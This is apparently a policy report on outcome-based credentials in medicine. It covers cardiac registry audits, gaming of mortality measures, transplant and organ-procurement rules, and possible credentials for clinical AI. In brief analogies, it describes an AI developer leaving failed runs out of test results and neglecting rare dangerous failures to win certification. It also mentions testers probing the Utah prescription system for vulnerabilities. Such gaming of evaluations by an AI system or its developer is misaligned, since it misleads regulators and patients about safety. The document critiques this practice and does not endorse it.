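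The state also had auditors compare samples of the registry data with medical records. Expected mortality did not differ significantly whether it was calculated from the audited data or from the hospitals' submissions, which is good evidence against widespread false coding. But the state first audited the data in 1989 and began annual audits only in 1992, so it did no audits in the two years when the percentages were climbing. An overall comparison could also miss a few hospitals that exaggerated.

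The audits also cast doubt on part of the state's explanation. If hospitals had badly underrecorded illness in 1989, that year's audit should have found expected mortality to be too low, and Chassin and colleagues report similar findings from every audit. The state's point about new definitions is therefore more convincing. The new definitions probably explain most of the increase, and upcoding probably explains some of the rest, since Hannan's team later found hospitals with inflated risk factors. Either way, expected deaths rose faster than patients' actual illness, which would make New York's 41 percent decline in adjusted mortality look larger than it was.

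### Upcoding with true entries

A hospital can also make its patients look sicker without writing anything false. For *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, Ganeshan and Baburi (2021) surveyed all 257 trainee heart and chest surgeons in the UK, of whom 44 responded, and interviewed ten trainees. Asked whether "any surgeons" upcode, 20 respondents thought they probably or definitely do, 11 thought they don't, and 13 said maybe. A yes to that question doesn't mean that the practice is common, and most respondents considered the submitted data accurate.

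In interviews, one trainee said that if you test every patient's lungs, you will now and then find someone with poor lung function. Another said that a surgeon with several readings of the blood pressure in a patient's lungs could report the highest. Trainees mostly called such practices legitimate and attributed them to caution. An auditor comparing the registry with the chart would find that they agree.

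A stricter definition can prevent some of this, for example by specifying which of several readings counts. Extra testing is harder to deal with, because the illnesses it finds are real and finding them may help the patient. But it also makes the comparison unfair to hospitals that test less.

### Missing patients and missing deaths

Hannan's team in New York also found hospitals that had left out patients who died. An AI developer could similarly leave failed runs out of its test results. To catch such omissions, auditors need a list of patients that the hospital didn't prepare for the registry. Shahian and colleagues recommend using the operating-room log. New York compares each hospital's list with a statewide database of hospital discharges before it publishes anything.

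A database can be nearly complete and still understate deaths. When researchers compared the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' database with the operations that hospitals had billed to Medicare, they found it 98 percent complete in 2012. At that rate, hospitals that did 1,000 operations would submit 980. If they reported 20 deaths and the 20 missing patients had also died, the true number of deaths would be twice the reported number. Auditors therefore have to find out which patients are missing and what happened to them.

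Massachusetts does this for angioplasty by checking its registry against the records of hospital stays that hospitals file separately. The state's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Intervention FY14 Annual Report* (Massachusetts Department of Public Health, 2016) describes 47 possible omissions, of which hospitals confirmed 16. The year before, Mass-DAC had found ten. Sixteen omissions in 12,439 admissions is about one in 780, too few to suggest widespread concealment. But the state's 24 hospitals had only 169 deaths, or about seven each, so even one hidden death could affect a hospital's rating.

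The state then looks for unreported deaths by matching patients' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers with its own death records and, for patients who live out of state, with a national index. In both years it found no unreported deaths in the hospital.

Hospitals report deaths much less reliably after patients go home. New York counts any death during the hospital stay and any death within 30 days of surgery, wherever it happens. The two death rates that the New York State Department of Health gives for 2015 suggest that about a fifth of the state's 130 bypass deaths came after discharge. Hannan, Samadashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Hospital 30-day Deaths After Cardiac Surgery Are Often Underreported*, checked 54,442 New York heart surgery patients against official death records. Hospitals had missed more than 30 percent of the deaths after discharge for seven of the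 ten kinds of operation studied, and more than 40 percent for five of them. Adding the missing deaths revealed another high-mortality outlier in valve surgery.

These omissions need not be deliberate, since a hospital may never hear that a former patient has died. But they make hospitals that don't follow up look better. A hospital that phones every patient a month after surgery will report more deaths than one that never calls, unless the state checks death records for both.

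### Claims that a patient should not count

Hospitals can most easily move a patient into an excluded category when the category depends on their own judgment. New York removed 610 heart surgery patients from its 2013–2015 results because hospitals had recorded them as in cardiogenic shock. Under this rule, a hospital that overstates how sick a patient was can remove that patient's death from its results.

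In Massachusetts, a panel of doctors rules on every request to exclude an angioplasty patient as an "exceptional risk", and it has rejected most of them. The panel upheld 7 of 26 requests in 2009, according to Shahian and colleagues, and 7 of 19 in fiscal 2012, according to Mass-DAC. In fiscal 2014 it upheld 2 of 11. Reviewers accepted "compassionate use" claims, which keep the patient in the results but raise the predicted risk, much more often. They accepted 71 percent of these in 2009 and 78 percent in fiscal 2014.

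Hospitals could have misjudged the rules, so the number of rejections is not a count of attempted frauds. The state created the exceptional-risk category for fiscal 2009, and hospitals filed the earliest claims before they could know how strictly the panel would interpret the rules. A claim must also show both that the patient faced an extreme risk the model leaves out and that no option was better than angioplasty. The state's fiscal 2014 report originally printed "or" between these conditions, an error the state corrected in March 2017. Hospitals had filed their claims before that report came out, so the misprint may not have misled anyone, but it shows how easily people could confuse the rule.

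An honest doctor's claim could fail for other reasons. A patient doesn't qualify just because heart surgeons refused to operate, or because the death had nothing to do with the heart. The doctor has to send a detailed letter, the supporting records and images of the procedure, so a sound claim might fail because documents are missing. Since a hospital loses little by asking, it has reason to submit doubtful cases and let the panel decide.

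Even a hospital that filed claims only for patients who died would not necessarily be cheating, because it has no reason to do the paperwork for survivors. Stronger evidence of intent would be charts that contradict the claims, or a hospital whose claims the panel rejects far more often than other hospitals' year after year. The yearly totals can't show either of these, but they do show that someone has to check every exclusion, because most of these claims would otherwise have removed patients the panel thought belonged in the results.

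### Palliative care codes in England

A hospital can also make a death count for less while keeping the patient in the results. The English hospital mortality ratio used a higher predicted risk of death for patients coded as receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure disease. Suppose a pneumonia patient's predicted risk is 20 percent without the palliative code and 70 percent with it. If the patient dies, the death adds 0.8 to the hospital's excess over expected deaths without the code, but only 0.3 with it.

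Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) report in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day* that the share of deaths British hospitals recorded under palliative care rose sharply from 2006 to 2013. They take this as a sign that hospitals were adjusting their records in response to the ratio. One of their sources is a report by Dr Foster, the company the ratio was named after, which had an interest in defending it.

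The timing and the incentive make gaming plausible, but they don't rule out an innocent explanation. Hospitals may have given more dying patients palliative care, or started to record care they had been giving all along. The national increase alone doesn't show how much was due to gaming. Charts could help settle the question by showing whether a palliative care specialist saw the patient, and whether the hospital added the code before or after the death. It would also help to know whether the code spread fastest at hospitals that had just received a bad ratio.

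Growing use of the palliative care code distorts comparisons even when the coding is honest, because a hospital with a palliative care team can look safer than one that treats the same kinds of patients without a team. Leaving the code out of the model would remove the incentive to overuse it, but a hospital that takes in many dying patients would then look dangerous.

### Deaths just after the thirtieth day

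If only deaths within 30 days of surgery count toward a hospital's reported mortality, the hospital could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31. Transplant doctors in New Jersey reportedly kept one heart patient alive for the sake of a survival statistic. To find out whether such delays are common, Qiu and colleagues examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Postponed deaths should make mortality jump right after day 30, but mortality did not rise significantly from days 26–30 to days 31–35 at any of the hospitals.

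The result for individual hospitals is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the test, as the researchers describe it, could not have flagged any hospital, however many deaths the hospital delayed. Testing 158 hospitals will give some false alarms by chance, so the researchers required a p-value of 0.00029 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result at most about 3 times in 10,000. But the test compared five daily death rates with five others by rank. Ten values can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so even if all five later days had higher death rates than all five earlier ones, the p-value could not fall below 1/252, or about 0.004, which is more than ten times the limit.

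The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It has no sudden drop around day 30, so it is unlikely that many hospitals were delaying deaths, though a few could have been. The study also covered mostly large urban hospitals and counted only deaths in the hospital. Payments did not yet depend on the measure, so hospitals had less reason to manipulate it than they might have later.

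Bypass surgery in New York and Massachusetts is a better test, because those states publish the results. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of those states by May Hua's group, which also found no increase in deaths right after day 30. *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that result for New York's bypass hospitals. If some hospitals were postponing many deaths by a few days or weeks, they should have looked worse when deaths were counted for 90 days.

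New York's rules also give hospitals little to gain from keeping a dying patient alive past 30 days or discharging one early. The state counts a patient who dies in the hospital on day 40, and one who goes to a hospice and dies within 30 days of surgery. Until fiscal 2015, Massachusetts's angioplasty reports were easier to manipulate because they counted only deaths before discharge, so a hospital could improve its figures by sending a dying patient elsewhere.

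### Checking the charts

Lists and death registries can reveal missing patients and deaths, but only the medical chart can show whether a patient was as sick as the hospital reported, so some auditors read a random sample of charts. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons audits a tenth of its participants each year and finds that 96 to 97 percent of the data are accurate. That average can hide serious upcoding of rare conditions. If 2 percent of a hospital's patients are in shock and it records 4 percent, it has doubled the rate, but its shock entries are still correct for 98 percent of all patients.

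Massachusetts instead reviews the records that most affect the score. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *PCI Patient Outcome Data Requirements* requires hospitals to submit data on every angioplasty patient and allows the state to audit them. Reviewers ask for the files of every patient who died, who was coded as being in shock, or for whom the hospital claimed compassionate use or exceptional risk. In fiscal 2014 they reviewed 463 records, about 4 percent of admissions, and made 161 changes. They also obtained images of the procedure for each patient who died. The reviewers were 19 doctors and 3 data managers who volunteered from 11 of the state's 24 angioplasty programs. Hospitals could appeal the reviewers' decisions.

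This approach covers all the deaths at a modest cost, but it makes intent harder to judge. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, while upcoding makes patients look sicker. If reviewers pull the file of every patient coded as being in shock, they will find patients who weren't in shock but miss many whose shock the hospital failed to record. Most of the errors they find will favor the hospital, even if it made just as many that hurt it. A random sample of the remaining files would show whether the errors balance out.

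When New York finds significant coding problems, it makes the hospital correct its data and monitors it afterward. This is a reasonable response to sloppy records but a mild one to fraud, and auditors often can't tell the two apart.

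## When measured outcomes decide who may operate

Organ transplantation has the strictest performance-based credentials in American medicine. From 2007 to 2019, a transplant program whose patients did badly could lose its Medicare approval, and few programs can do without Medicare's payments. A heart surgery program with a bad report card, by contrast, can usually stay open while it tries to improve. The nonprofits that recover organs from deceased donors, called organ procurement organizations (OPOs), also need federal certification to work in their assigned territories. The government is about to use a ranking of OPOs' results for the first time to decide which of them keep their territories.

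### Medicare's survival standard

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the successor to the agency that published hospital death rates in 1986, issued its transplant rule in March 2007. It compared each program's results one year after surgery with those a national risk model predicted for the same patients and organs. It counted both deaths and graft failures, in which the transplanted organ stops working. With O for observed failures and E for expected ones, a program fell short only if it met all three of these conditions:

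O − E > 3

O / E > 1.5

one-sided p-value < 0.05

The first condition protects small programs from a verdict based on one or two extra deaths. The second requires a gap large enough to matter, and the third requires one that chance would rarely produce. The hardest condition to meet depends on the program's size, as a Poisson calculation for two invented programs shows.

| Failures needed to meet each condition | Small program (4 expected) | Large program (20 expected) |
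|---|---|---|
| O − E > 3 | 8 | 24 |
| O / E > 1.5 | 7 | 31 |
| p < 0.05 | 9 | 29 |
| **All three, 2007 rule** | **9** | **31** |
| **All three, with the ratio raised to 1.85** | **9** | **38** |

The small program fails only if its results are more than twice as bad as expected, while the large one fails at about one and a half times the expected number. A program that fell short was not closed automatically. It could argue that mitigating factors explained its results, or sign an agreement to reform under supervision.

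CMS raised the ratio from 1.5 to 1.85 in 2016 because the standard had become stricter as national results improved. Expected failures are calculated from those results. If the average failure rate falls from 7 to 5 percent, a limit of 1.5 times the average falls from 10.5 to 7.5 percent, and a program with a steady 8 percent rate goes from passing to failing. At 1.85 times the new average, the limit is 9.25 percent and the program passes. The change helped only programs large enough that the ratio, rather than the test's other conditions, determined whether they failed. It also made the test much weaker for them. A large program with a true failure rate 50 percent above expectation had about a 45 percent chance of failing under the old ratio and about a 9 percent chance under the new one.

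In September 2019 CMS removed the survival standard from re-approval, as part of a broader rule to reduce regulatory burdens. New programs still have to meet it for their first approval. CMS said the standard had made some programs avoid certain patients and organs, the same concern doctors had raised about report cards in heart care.

### Transplant volume, declined organs and deaths on the waiting list

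The best-known evidence for CMS's concern is *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States*, by Jesse Schold and colleagues (2013). They followed 203 adult kidney programs, of which 46 received at least one low rating between January 2007 and July 2010. Those 46 programs performed an average of 22.4 fewer transplants by the end of the study, while the others performed 7.8 more. The low-rated programs also cut back on kidneys kept in cold storage for a long time, which tend to do worse.

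The gap of about 30 transplants per program comes to almost 1,400 across the 46. That isn't the number of transplants the country lost, because when one program declines a deceased donor's kidney, it can go to a patient at another. But transplants from living donors fell too, and a friend's or relative's kidney can't simply go to the next hospital on a list.

Schold's comparison can't show how much of the decline the Medicare rule caused. A program with a low rating may have been giving poor care, in which case fewer transplants there may have been good for patients. Private insurers and the national transplant network also used the ratings, so a program had reasons to be careful even if it never expected to lose Medicare approval. Patients may also have chosen other programs, or their doctors may have referred them elsewhere. Risk avoidance could explain why programs shrank after low ratings,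 but so could any of these other factors.

Research on declined organs has found large differences in how often patients get a chance at a transplant. Syed Ali Husain and colleagues (2019) studied about 280,000 kidney candidates who were offered at least one deceased donor's kidney from 2008 to 2015. The transplant program usually accepts or declines an offer on the patient's behalf. Candidates who died waiting had received a median of 16 offers, and about ten people a day died after a program had declined at least one kidney for them. Among heart candidates, Choi and colleagues (2020) found that the risk of dying on the waiting list was 27 percent lower for each 10-point increase in a program's acceptance rate.

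These findings strongly support measuring acceptance, but they provide little evidence about the 2007 rule. Every program in both studies was subject to the same rule, so differences between programs must come from something else, perhaps how strongly each one reacted to it. Many refusals are also sound, since a kidney that is wrong for one patient may suit another.

A before-and-after study by Natasha Dolgin and colleagues (2016) comes closer to testing the rule. They found that after it took effect, liver programs became about 16 percent more likely to remove patients from the waiting list as too sick for a transplant, but one-year survival among transplant recipients did not improve. Survival should have improved if programs were removing only patients for whom a transplant would have been futile. But the study had no comparison group, because the rule applied nationwide from the start.

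Programs that declined risky organs to protect their ratings may have overestimated the danger. Snyder and colleagues (2016) found that kidney programs that used more high-risk kidneys were no more likely to get a low rating, much as heart hospitals with the sickest patients did not score worse. As in heart care, the finding covers only the organs that programs chose to accept. It would also do little to reassure a program already close to the limit.

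### Newark Beth Israel

The heart transplant program at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey faced that pressure in 2019. Its one-year survival rate had fallen to 84.2 percent, compared with about 91 percent nationally. In September 2018 its surgeons had transplanted a heart into a 61-year-old man who suffered brain damage and never woke up. In October 2019 Caroline Chen of ProPublica reported on recordings of staff meetings from that spring. The program's director told colleagues that they needed to keep the man alive until June 30, a date that mattered for the next national survival report, and put off a discussion with his family about ending aggressive treatment. The director argued that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down," and called the plan unethical but practical.

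A single death can matter a great deal in a program this small. Six deaths among 38 patients give a survival rate of 84.2 percent, and a seventh lowers it to 81.6. Yet if 9 percent of the 38 patients were expected to die, the program would meet all three of Medicare's conditions only after eight deaths. How close Newark was to meeting them depended on its own numbers and case mix. Whatever the margin, fear of closure could have been greater than the formula alone justified, because a program with a falling survival rate can also lose referrals and insurance contracts.

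CMS sent investigators, who concluded in December 2019 that the program had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious finding. They found that the program had not made improvements that its own reviews of bad outcomes had recommended. The hospital disputed some of the findings but submitted a plan to correct the problems. It had earlier objected that excerpts from long, confidential medical discussions could mislead out of context.

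Those objections don't account for the talk of a reporting date, though one hospital's recordings can't show how common such conversations are. Three days before ProPublica's story appeared, CMS had published the rule that ended the survival standard for re-approval, but the meetings took place while the standard still applied.

### Measures that count patients who are still waiting

Survival rates after transplantation leave out patients who never received an organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list under a federal contract, has therefore added two measures to its own reviews of transplant programs. Since July 2023 it has measured how often programs accept the organs they are offered, and since July 2024 how many patients die before receiving a transplant. It also measures survival of the transplanted organ separately for the first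 90 days and the rest of the first year.

The acceptance measure compares a program with what an average program would have done with the same offers:

acceptance ratio = (offers accepted + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2)

Adding 2 to both the accepted and expected counts pulls the ratios of programs with few offers toward 1, which is a form of shrinkage. A program that accepted 6 organs when an average one would have accepted 30 has a ratio of (6 + 2) / (30 + 2), or 0.25. The network reviews adult programs whose true ratio is probably below 0.30, so it looks only for extreme caution in accepting organs. These reviews usually lead to questions and improvement plans and do not decide Medicare approval.

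With all the measures in place, a program that declines a usable heart risks a worse score on acceptance, and also on waiting-list deaths if the patient dies. It can still protect its scores by keeping risky patients off the list, which is as hard to detect as the avoidance of risky patients in bypass surgery.

Medicare now rewards kidney programs directly for doing more transplants. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model, which began in July 2025 at about half of the country's kidney programs, scores hospitals out of 100. Up to 60 points depend on the number of transplants, 20 on offer acceptance and 20 on how long the transplanted kidneys keep working. PolicyRisk's *Medicare Tweaks Payment Rules to Boost Organ Transplants* (2025) gives the formula for hospitals that score above 60:

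bonus = ((score − 60) / 40) × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

A hospital that scores 80 and performs 50 Medicare transplants earns $375,000. From the second year, a hospital that scores below 40 owes money. These incentives are the opposite of those under the 2007 rule, because a program now loses points for being cautious and risks little by being bold. The kidney survival measure originally had no risk adjustment. CMS's *Medicare Program Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) revised the model from July 2026, adding risk adjustment in line with the national registry's methods, according to ACDIS's *CMS issues final rule making changes to the Increasing Organ Transplant Access*. CMS had also proposed telling patients about organs that their hospitals declined for them, but dropped the idea after hospitals and others objected.

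### Three tiers for organ procurement organizations

While Medicare was retreating from survival standards for transplant programs, it was building a tougher system for organ procurement organizations (OPOs), which supply those programs with organs. Each OPO has a monopoly in its territory, and hospitals there must work with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) argues that OPOs have faced no competition since the 1980s. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for organs, and supporters of reform believe that weak OPOs leave thousands of usable organs unrecovered.

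Under the rule that CMS finalized in December 2020, each OPO gets two scores:

donation rate = donors / potential donors

transplantation rate = organs transplanted / potential donors

Potential donors are people aged 75 or younger who died in the territory's hospitals of causes compatible with donation. CMS now counts them from death certificates, whereas OPOs used to report eligible deaths themselves and could improve their rates by reporting fewer. An OPO also can't raise its rates by turning down difficult donors, because their deaths count whether or not it pursues them. In both respects the design is better than that of most surgical report cards.

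CMS then compares the rates with those of all territories in the previous year. An OPO reaches tier 1 if it matches the top quarter on both measures, and tier 2 if it matches at least the median on both. Otherwise it falls into tier 3. CMS uses the upper end of the confidence interval for each OPO's rate, which gives the OPO the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the median donation rate is 11 percent. An OPO with 200 donors out of 2,000 potential ones has a rate of 10 percent, but its upper limit is about 11.1 percent, so it counts as matching the median on that measure.

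A tier 1 OPO keeps its territory if it meets the other requirements, a tier 2 OPO has to compete for it, and a tier 3 OPO loses it. CMS initially estimated that the rule could eliminate nearly 40 percent of OPOs, according to a complaint summarized by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse in *New England Donor Services, Inc. v. United States Department of Health*.

The scores have since improved. When CMS (2026) proposed changes to the rule, it reported that the number of tier 1 OPOs had doubled from 15 to 30 between 2021 and 2023, while the number in tier 3 had fallen from 24 to 10. (More than a quarter of OPOs can match the "top quarter" because the benchmark comes from the previous year and the confidence interval is applied in their favor.) CMS credits the reforms with a 31 percent increase in donors and a 25 percent increase in transplants over four years.

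The gains are real, but the claim that the rule caused them has the same weakness as New York's 41 percent. The rule covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group, and donation was already rising quickly. The number of deceased donors rose from about 9,080 in 2015 to 11,870 in 2019, according to national transplant network figures. That is also a 31 percent increase in four years, and it came before CMS had finalized the rule. Transplants rose by about 28 percent over the same period. The rule may have kept growth from slowing, but the totals don't show that it sped growth up.

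OPOs that oppose the rule say the measures miss important differences between territories. In their Florida lawsuit, they called the rates "substantially influenced by factors beyond" their control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Organ Transplant Groups Sue to Block HHS 'Hunger Games' Rule* (2025). They have a point, because CMS adjusts the transplantation rate for age but not for the many other things that affect whether a family agrees to donation or a hospital accepts an organ. An OPO can recover a good kidney and lose credit for it because local transplant programs are cautious about accepting organs.

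### Research pancreata

The transplantation rate also had a loophole. A federal law requires Medicare to count pancreases used for research on insulin-making islet cells when it certifies OPOs. The 2020 rule counted each of these pancreases as a transplanted organ. An OPO that delivered 1,200 organs to patients and 64 pancreases to laboratories got credit for 1,264 transplants.

Research pancreases are an easy way to raise the rate, since the OPO doesn't need to find a matching patient or persuade a surgeon to accept the organ. They rose to 5.1 percent of organs counted as transplants, and six OPOs would have been in a lower tier without them. Islet research has value, and some OPOs may have been responding to demand from scientists. But the rise followed a new reward for supplying these organs, which is the pattern metric gaming would produce, and for those six OPOs it affected who would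 keep a territory.

In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting research pancreases in the transplantation rate. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026) would keep them in the donation rate, because the law requires that they count somewhere. Someone who gave only a pancreas for research would still count as a donor, so the proposal would close the loophole in only one of the two rates. To make sure the research is legitimate, CMS also wants OPOs to keep records of research organs, including approval from an ethics board or similar body where appropriate.

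A final version of the rule takes effect on January 4, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's updated list of related regulations. PolicyRisk mentions new definitions, competition rules and appeal procedures but does not say what became of the pancreas proposal.

### The lawsuits and the first decisions

OPOs brought at least four lawsuits against the 2020 rule. The first question in the Florida case was whether they could sue before losing their certification. CMS argued that they had to wait and appeal within the agency. Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Under Scrutiny in OPO Challenge to 2020 Final Rule* (2026) describes a problem with this argument for tier 2 OPOs, which have met the government's standards. If a tier 2 OPO lost its territory to a competitor, CMS might not decertify it, and it might then have nothing to appeal. CMS replied that it would recertify the OPO anyway, let it seek another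 territory, and decertify it in 2030 if it had not found one. The OPO could appeal then, but it would have had no work for years.

By October 2026 a Florida judge had let the rule go ahead, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. In a second case, in Washington, D.C., the parties filed an agreement to dismiss on September 18, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing a month later. The Clearinghouse also lists a challenge filed in February by ConnectLife, a New York OPO. The scores were having consequences before any of these cases ended. In March a Nevada court upheld CMS's decision to let a hospital switch to a different OPO, according to Crowell & Moring's *OPO Hospital Waiver Litigation* (2026). The old OPO had objected that CMS relied on interim scores and ignored other evidence.

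The 2026 recertification has not yet removed any OPO for a low tier, because CMS (2026) scheduled decisions on tiers 2 and 3 for after the new rule takes effect. Current agreements expire in January 2027. The decisions will rest on 2024 data, which will be at least two years old by then.

### Network for Hope

The government has meanwhile moved against two OPOs on other grounds, including safety. On August 5, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, began to decertify Network for Hope, the OPO for Kentucky and parts of Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. Federal reviewers had examined 351 cases from 2021 to 2024 in which someone authorized donation but the OPO did not complete it. They found concerning features in 103 cases (29.3 percent), including 73 in which the patient had neurological signs incompatible with donation. HHS also cited poor neurological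 assessments, questionable consent practices and evidence that some patients may not have been dead when the recovery process began. A CMS review in May 2026 found that problems persisted after a year of monitoring.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said reviewers had found serious deficiencies in nearly 30 percent of the cases they examined (News From The States, 2026). The reviewers looked only at donations that did not go ahead, where problems are more likely to turn up, so the figure doesn't apply to all of the OPO's donors, but it is still alarming. The House Ways and Means Committee is investigating separate allegations of improper billing, conflicts of interest and the pursuit of unusable organs to profit from tissue (*Second Tax-Exempt Organ Procurement Organization Under Investigation by Ways & Means Committee*, 2026).

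Network for Hope disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal, according to Mukherjee's *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* (2026). CMS's *Notice to the Public of Network for Hope Organ Procurement Organization De-certification* (2026) set November 3 as the end of the group's Medicare agreement but allowed a temporary extension. It also ruled out competition for the territory until the appeals are over.

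Pressure to recover more organs may have contributed, although HHS did not blame its volume measures. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that a push for more transplants, encouraged by the government, had led to rushed or premature attempts to recover organs in several states. This explanation is possible for Network for Hope, since the cases there came after CMS finalized the tier rule, but the timing doesn't prove it.

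### Rewards for one task and neglect of another

Economists have a standard account of how such pressure could do harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, that a stronger reward for work that an employer can measure may draw effort away from work that it can't. Suppose a coordinator at an OPO divides effort between recovering organs (x), which counts toward the score, and checking whether patients should be donors at all (y), which doesn't. A simple version of the model gives the coordinator's satisfaction as

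m(x + y) + bx − ½(x² + y²) − gxy

Here m is how much the coordinator cares about each task for its own sake, and b is the reward for the measured one. The last two terms are the cost of effort. If g is positive, time spent on one task makes the other harder. The coordinator does best by choosing

x = (m(1 − g) + b) / (1 − g²)

y = (m(1 − g) − gb) / (1 − g²)

With m = 1 and g = 0.5, the result is as follows.

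| Reward for recovery (b) | Effort on recovery (x) | Effort on checking (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The coordinator cares about checking just as much in the last row as in the first, but now gives up more reward for each hour spent on it. An employer who saw only the middle column would conclude that the incentive worked very well. An AI developer that needs a high score on task completion to get its system certified could similarly neglect rare dangerous failures.

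The result depends on g. If g is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding recovery improves checking too. Better training and more staff could have that effect at an OPO. The earlier federal action gives this possibility some support. In September 2025 HHS moved to close Miami's OPO, citing unsafe practices, poor training, understaffing and chronic underperformance (HHS, 2025). Low output and poor safety seem to have had common causes there, so rewarding volume might have improved both. But it might also have led an understaffed organization to cut more corners. We can't tell from two cases which effect is more common.

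Holmström and Milgrom suggest either weakening the reward when important work goes unmeasured or giving the measured and unmeasured work to different people. CMS has not chosen to weaken the reward, and its 2026 proposal kept the focus on the number of donors and transplants. Kennedy has ordered every OPO to appoint a patient safety officer, which is a step toward dividing the work, though the officer still works for an organization whose survival depends on its volume.

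In 2000 Congress also told the agency to judge OPOs on their procedures and not just on a few outcome measures, as King & Spalding's *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations* explains. An OPO can therefore lose its certification for unsafe practices whatever its tier. This safeguard relies on inspectors to find the problem, and in Kentucky they began the decertification in 2026 after reviewing cases that went back to 2021.

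## What credentials for AI systems measure

When a transplant program loses its approval, the same organization did the work, received the score and bears the penalty. With AI, these roles often belong to different companies. A hospital may buy one company's diagnostic program that runs on another company's model, and either company may change its part several times a year. We therefore need to establish what an AI credential covers before asking whether it should depend on results.

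### Models, products and developers

A credential could cover one version of a model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators must specify for a score to be meaningful, including the model's name and version, any extra training for a special purpose, its settings, the tools it can use and its computing budget. A model that scored well with a search engine and an hour to work may do badly without them. The developer can answer for the accuracy of the test results and for selling the version it tested, but has little control over what customers do with the model.

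A credential could instead cover a product in a defined use, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions for adults in one state. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues for this option and defines a deployment as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

where M is the model, D its data, A the actions it can take, H the role of humans, C the controls for stopping it and U the intended use. If two hospitals use the same model but only one has a doctor check every answer, they have different deployments and need separate permission. The company that offers the product answers for it, together with the hospital that runs it and any clinician who approves its output.

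A credential could also cover the developer. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, Microsoft's health AI processes are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company's managers are responsible for following the procedures, but a patient can't learn from the certificate how often a Microsoft product gets a diagnosis wrong.

| What the credential covers | What has to stay the same | Who is mainly answerable |
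|---|---|---|
| A model version | The model, its settings, tools and computing budget | The developer, for the test results and the version it sells |
| A product in a defined use | All of that, plus the data, users and supervision | The company offering it and the hospital or clinician using it |
| A developer | The company's procedures | The company's managers |

### Credentials for clinical AI

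The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical AI programs as medical devices and clears each one for a stated use. A manufacturer usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence can include test results, but seldom includes evidence that patients did better. Under guidance the FDA issued in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes to its software and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. This addresses the problem of a product that keeps changing, though the manufacturer does the testing.

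Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The FDA has been looking for a more systematic approach, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect declines. This request doesn't require anyone to measure performance, whereas Medicare once required transplant programs to meet a survival standard.

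The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has focused on the hospitals that use AI. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should put people in charge of AI, protect patient data, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor tools after installing them and report safety problems confidentially. The two organizations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. That certification would be process-based, but the hospitals' monitoring could produce the data on results that a performance-based credential would need.

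Some lawmakers would treat the AI system itself as a clinician. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The comparison with a doctor's license is useful up to a point. Doctors pass exams, practice under supervision and then work alone, and an AI system could go through similar stages. But a medical board can discipline a doctor who wants to keep working, while suspending an AI system affects only the company behind it. And a doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a widely used model can harm patients everywhere on the same day. (A correction can also reach all of them on the same day.)

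### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying something close to a clinician's license. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a health technology startup, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

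In the first of the pilot's three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request, much as a senior doctor signs off on a trainee's orders. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the state's assessment after about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

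The clean safety record is encouraging, but it reflects the decisions of both the AI system and the doctors. If the system recommended a dangerous renewal and a doctor refused it, no patient was harmed. How often the doctors overruled the system is better evidence about the system itself.

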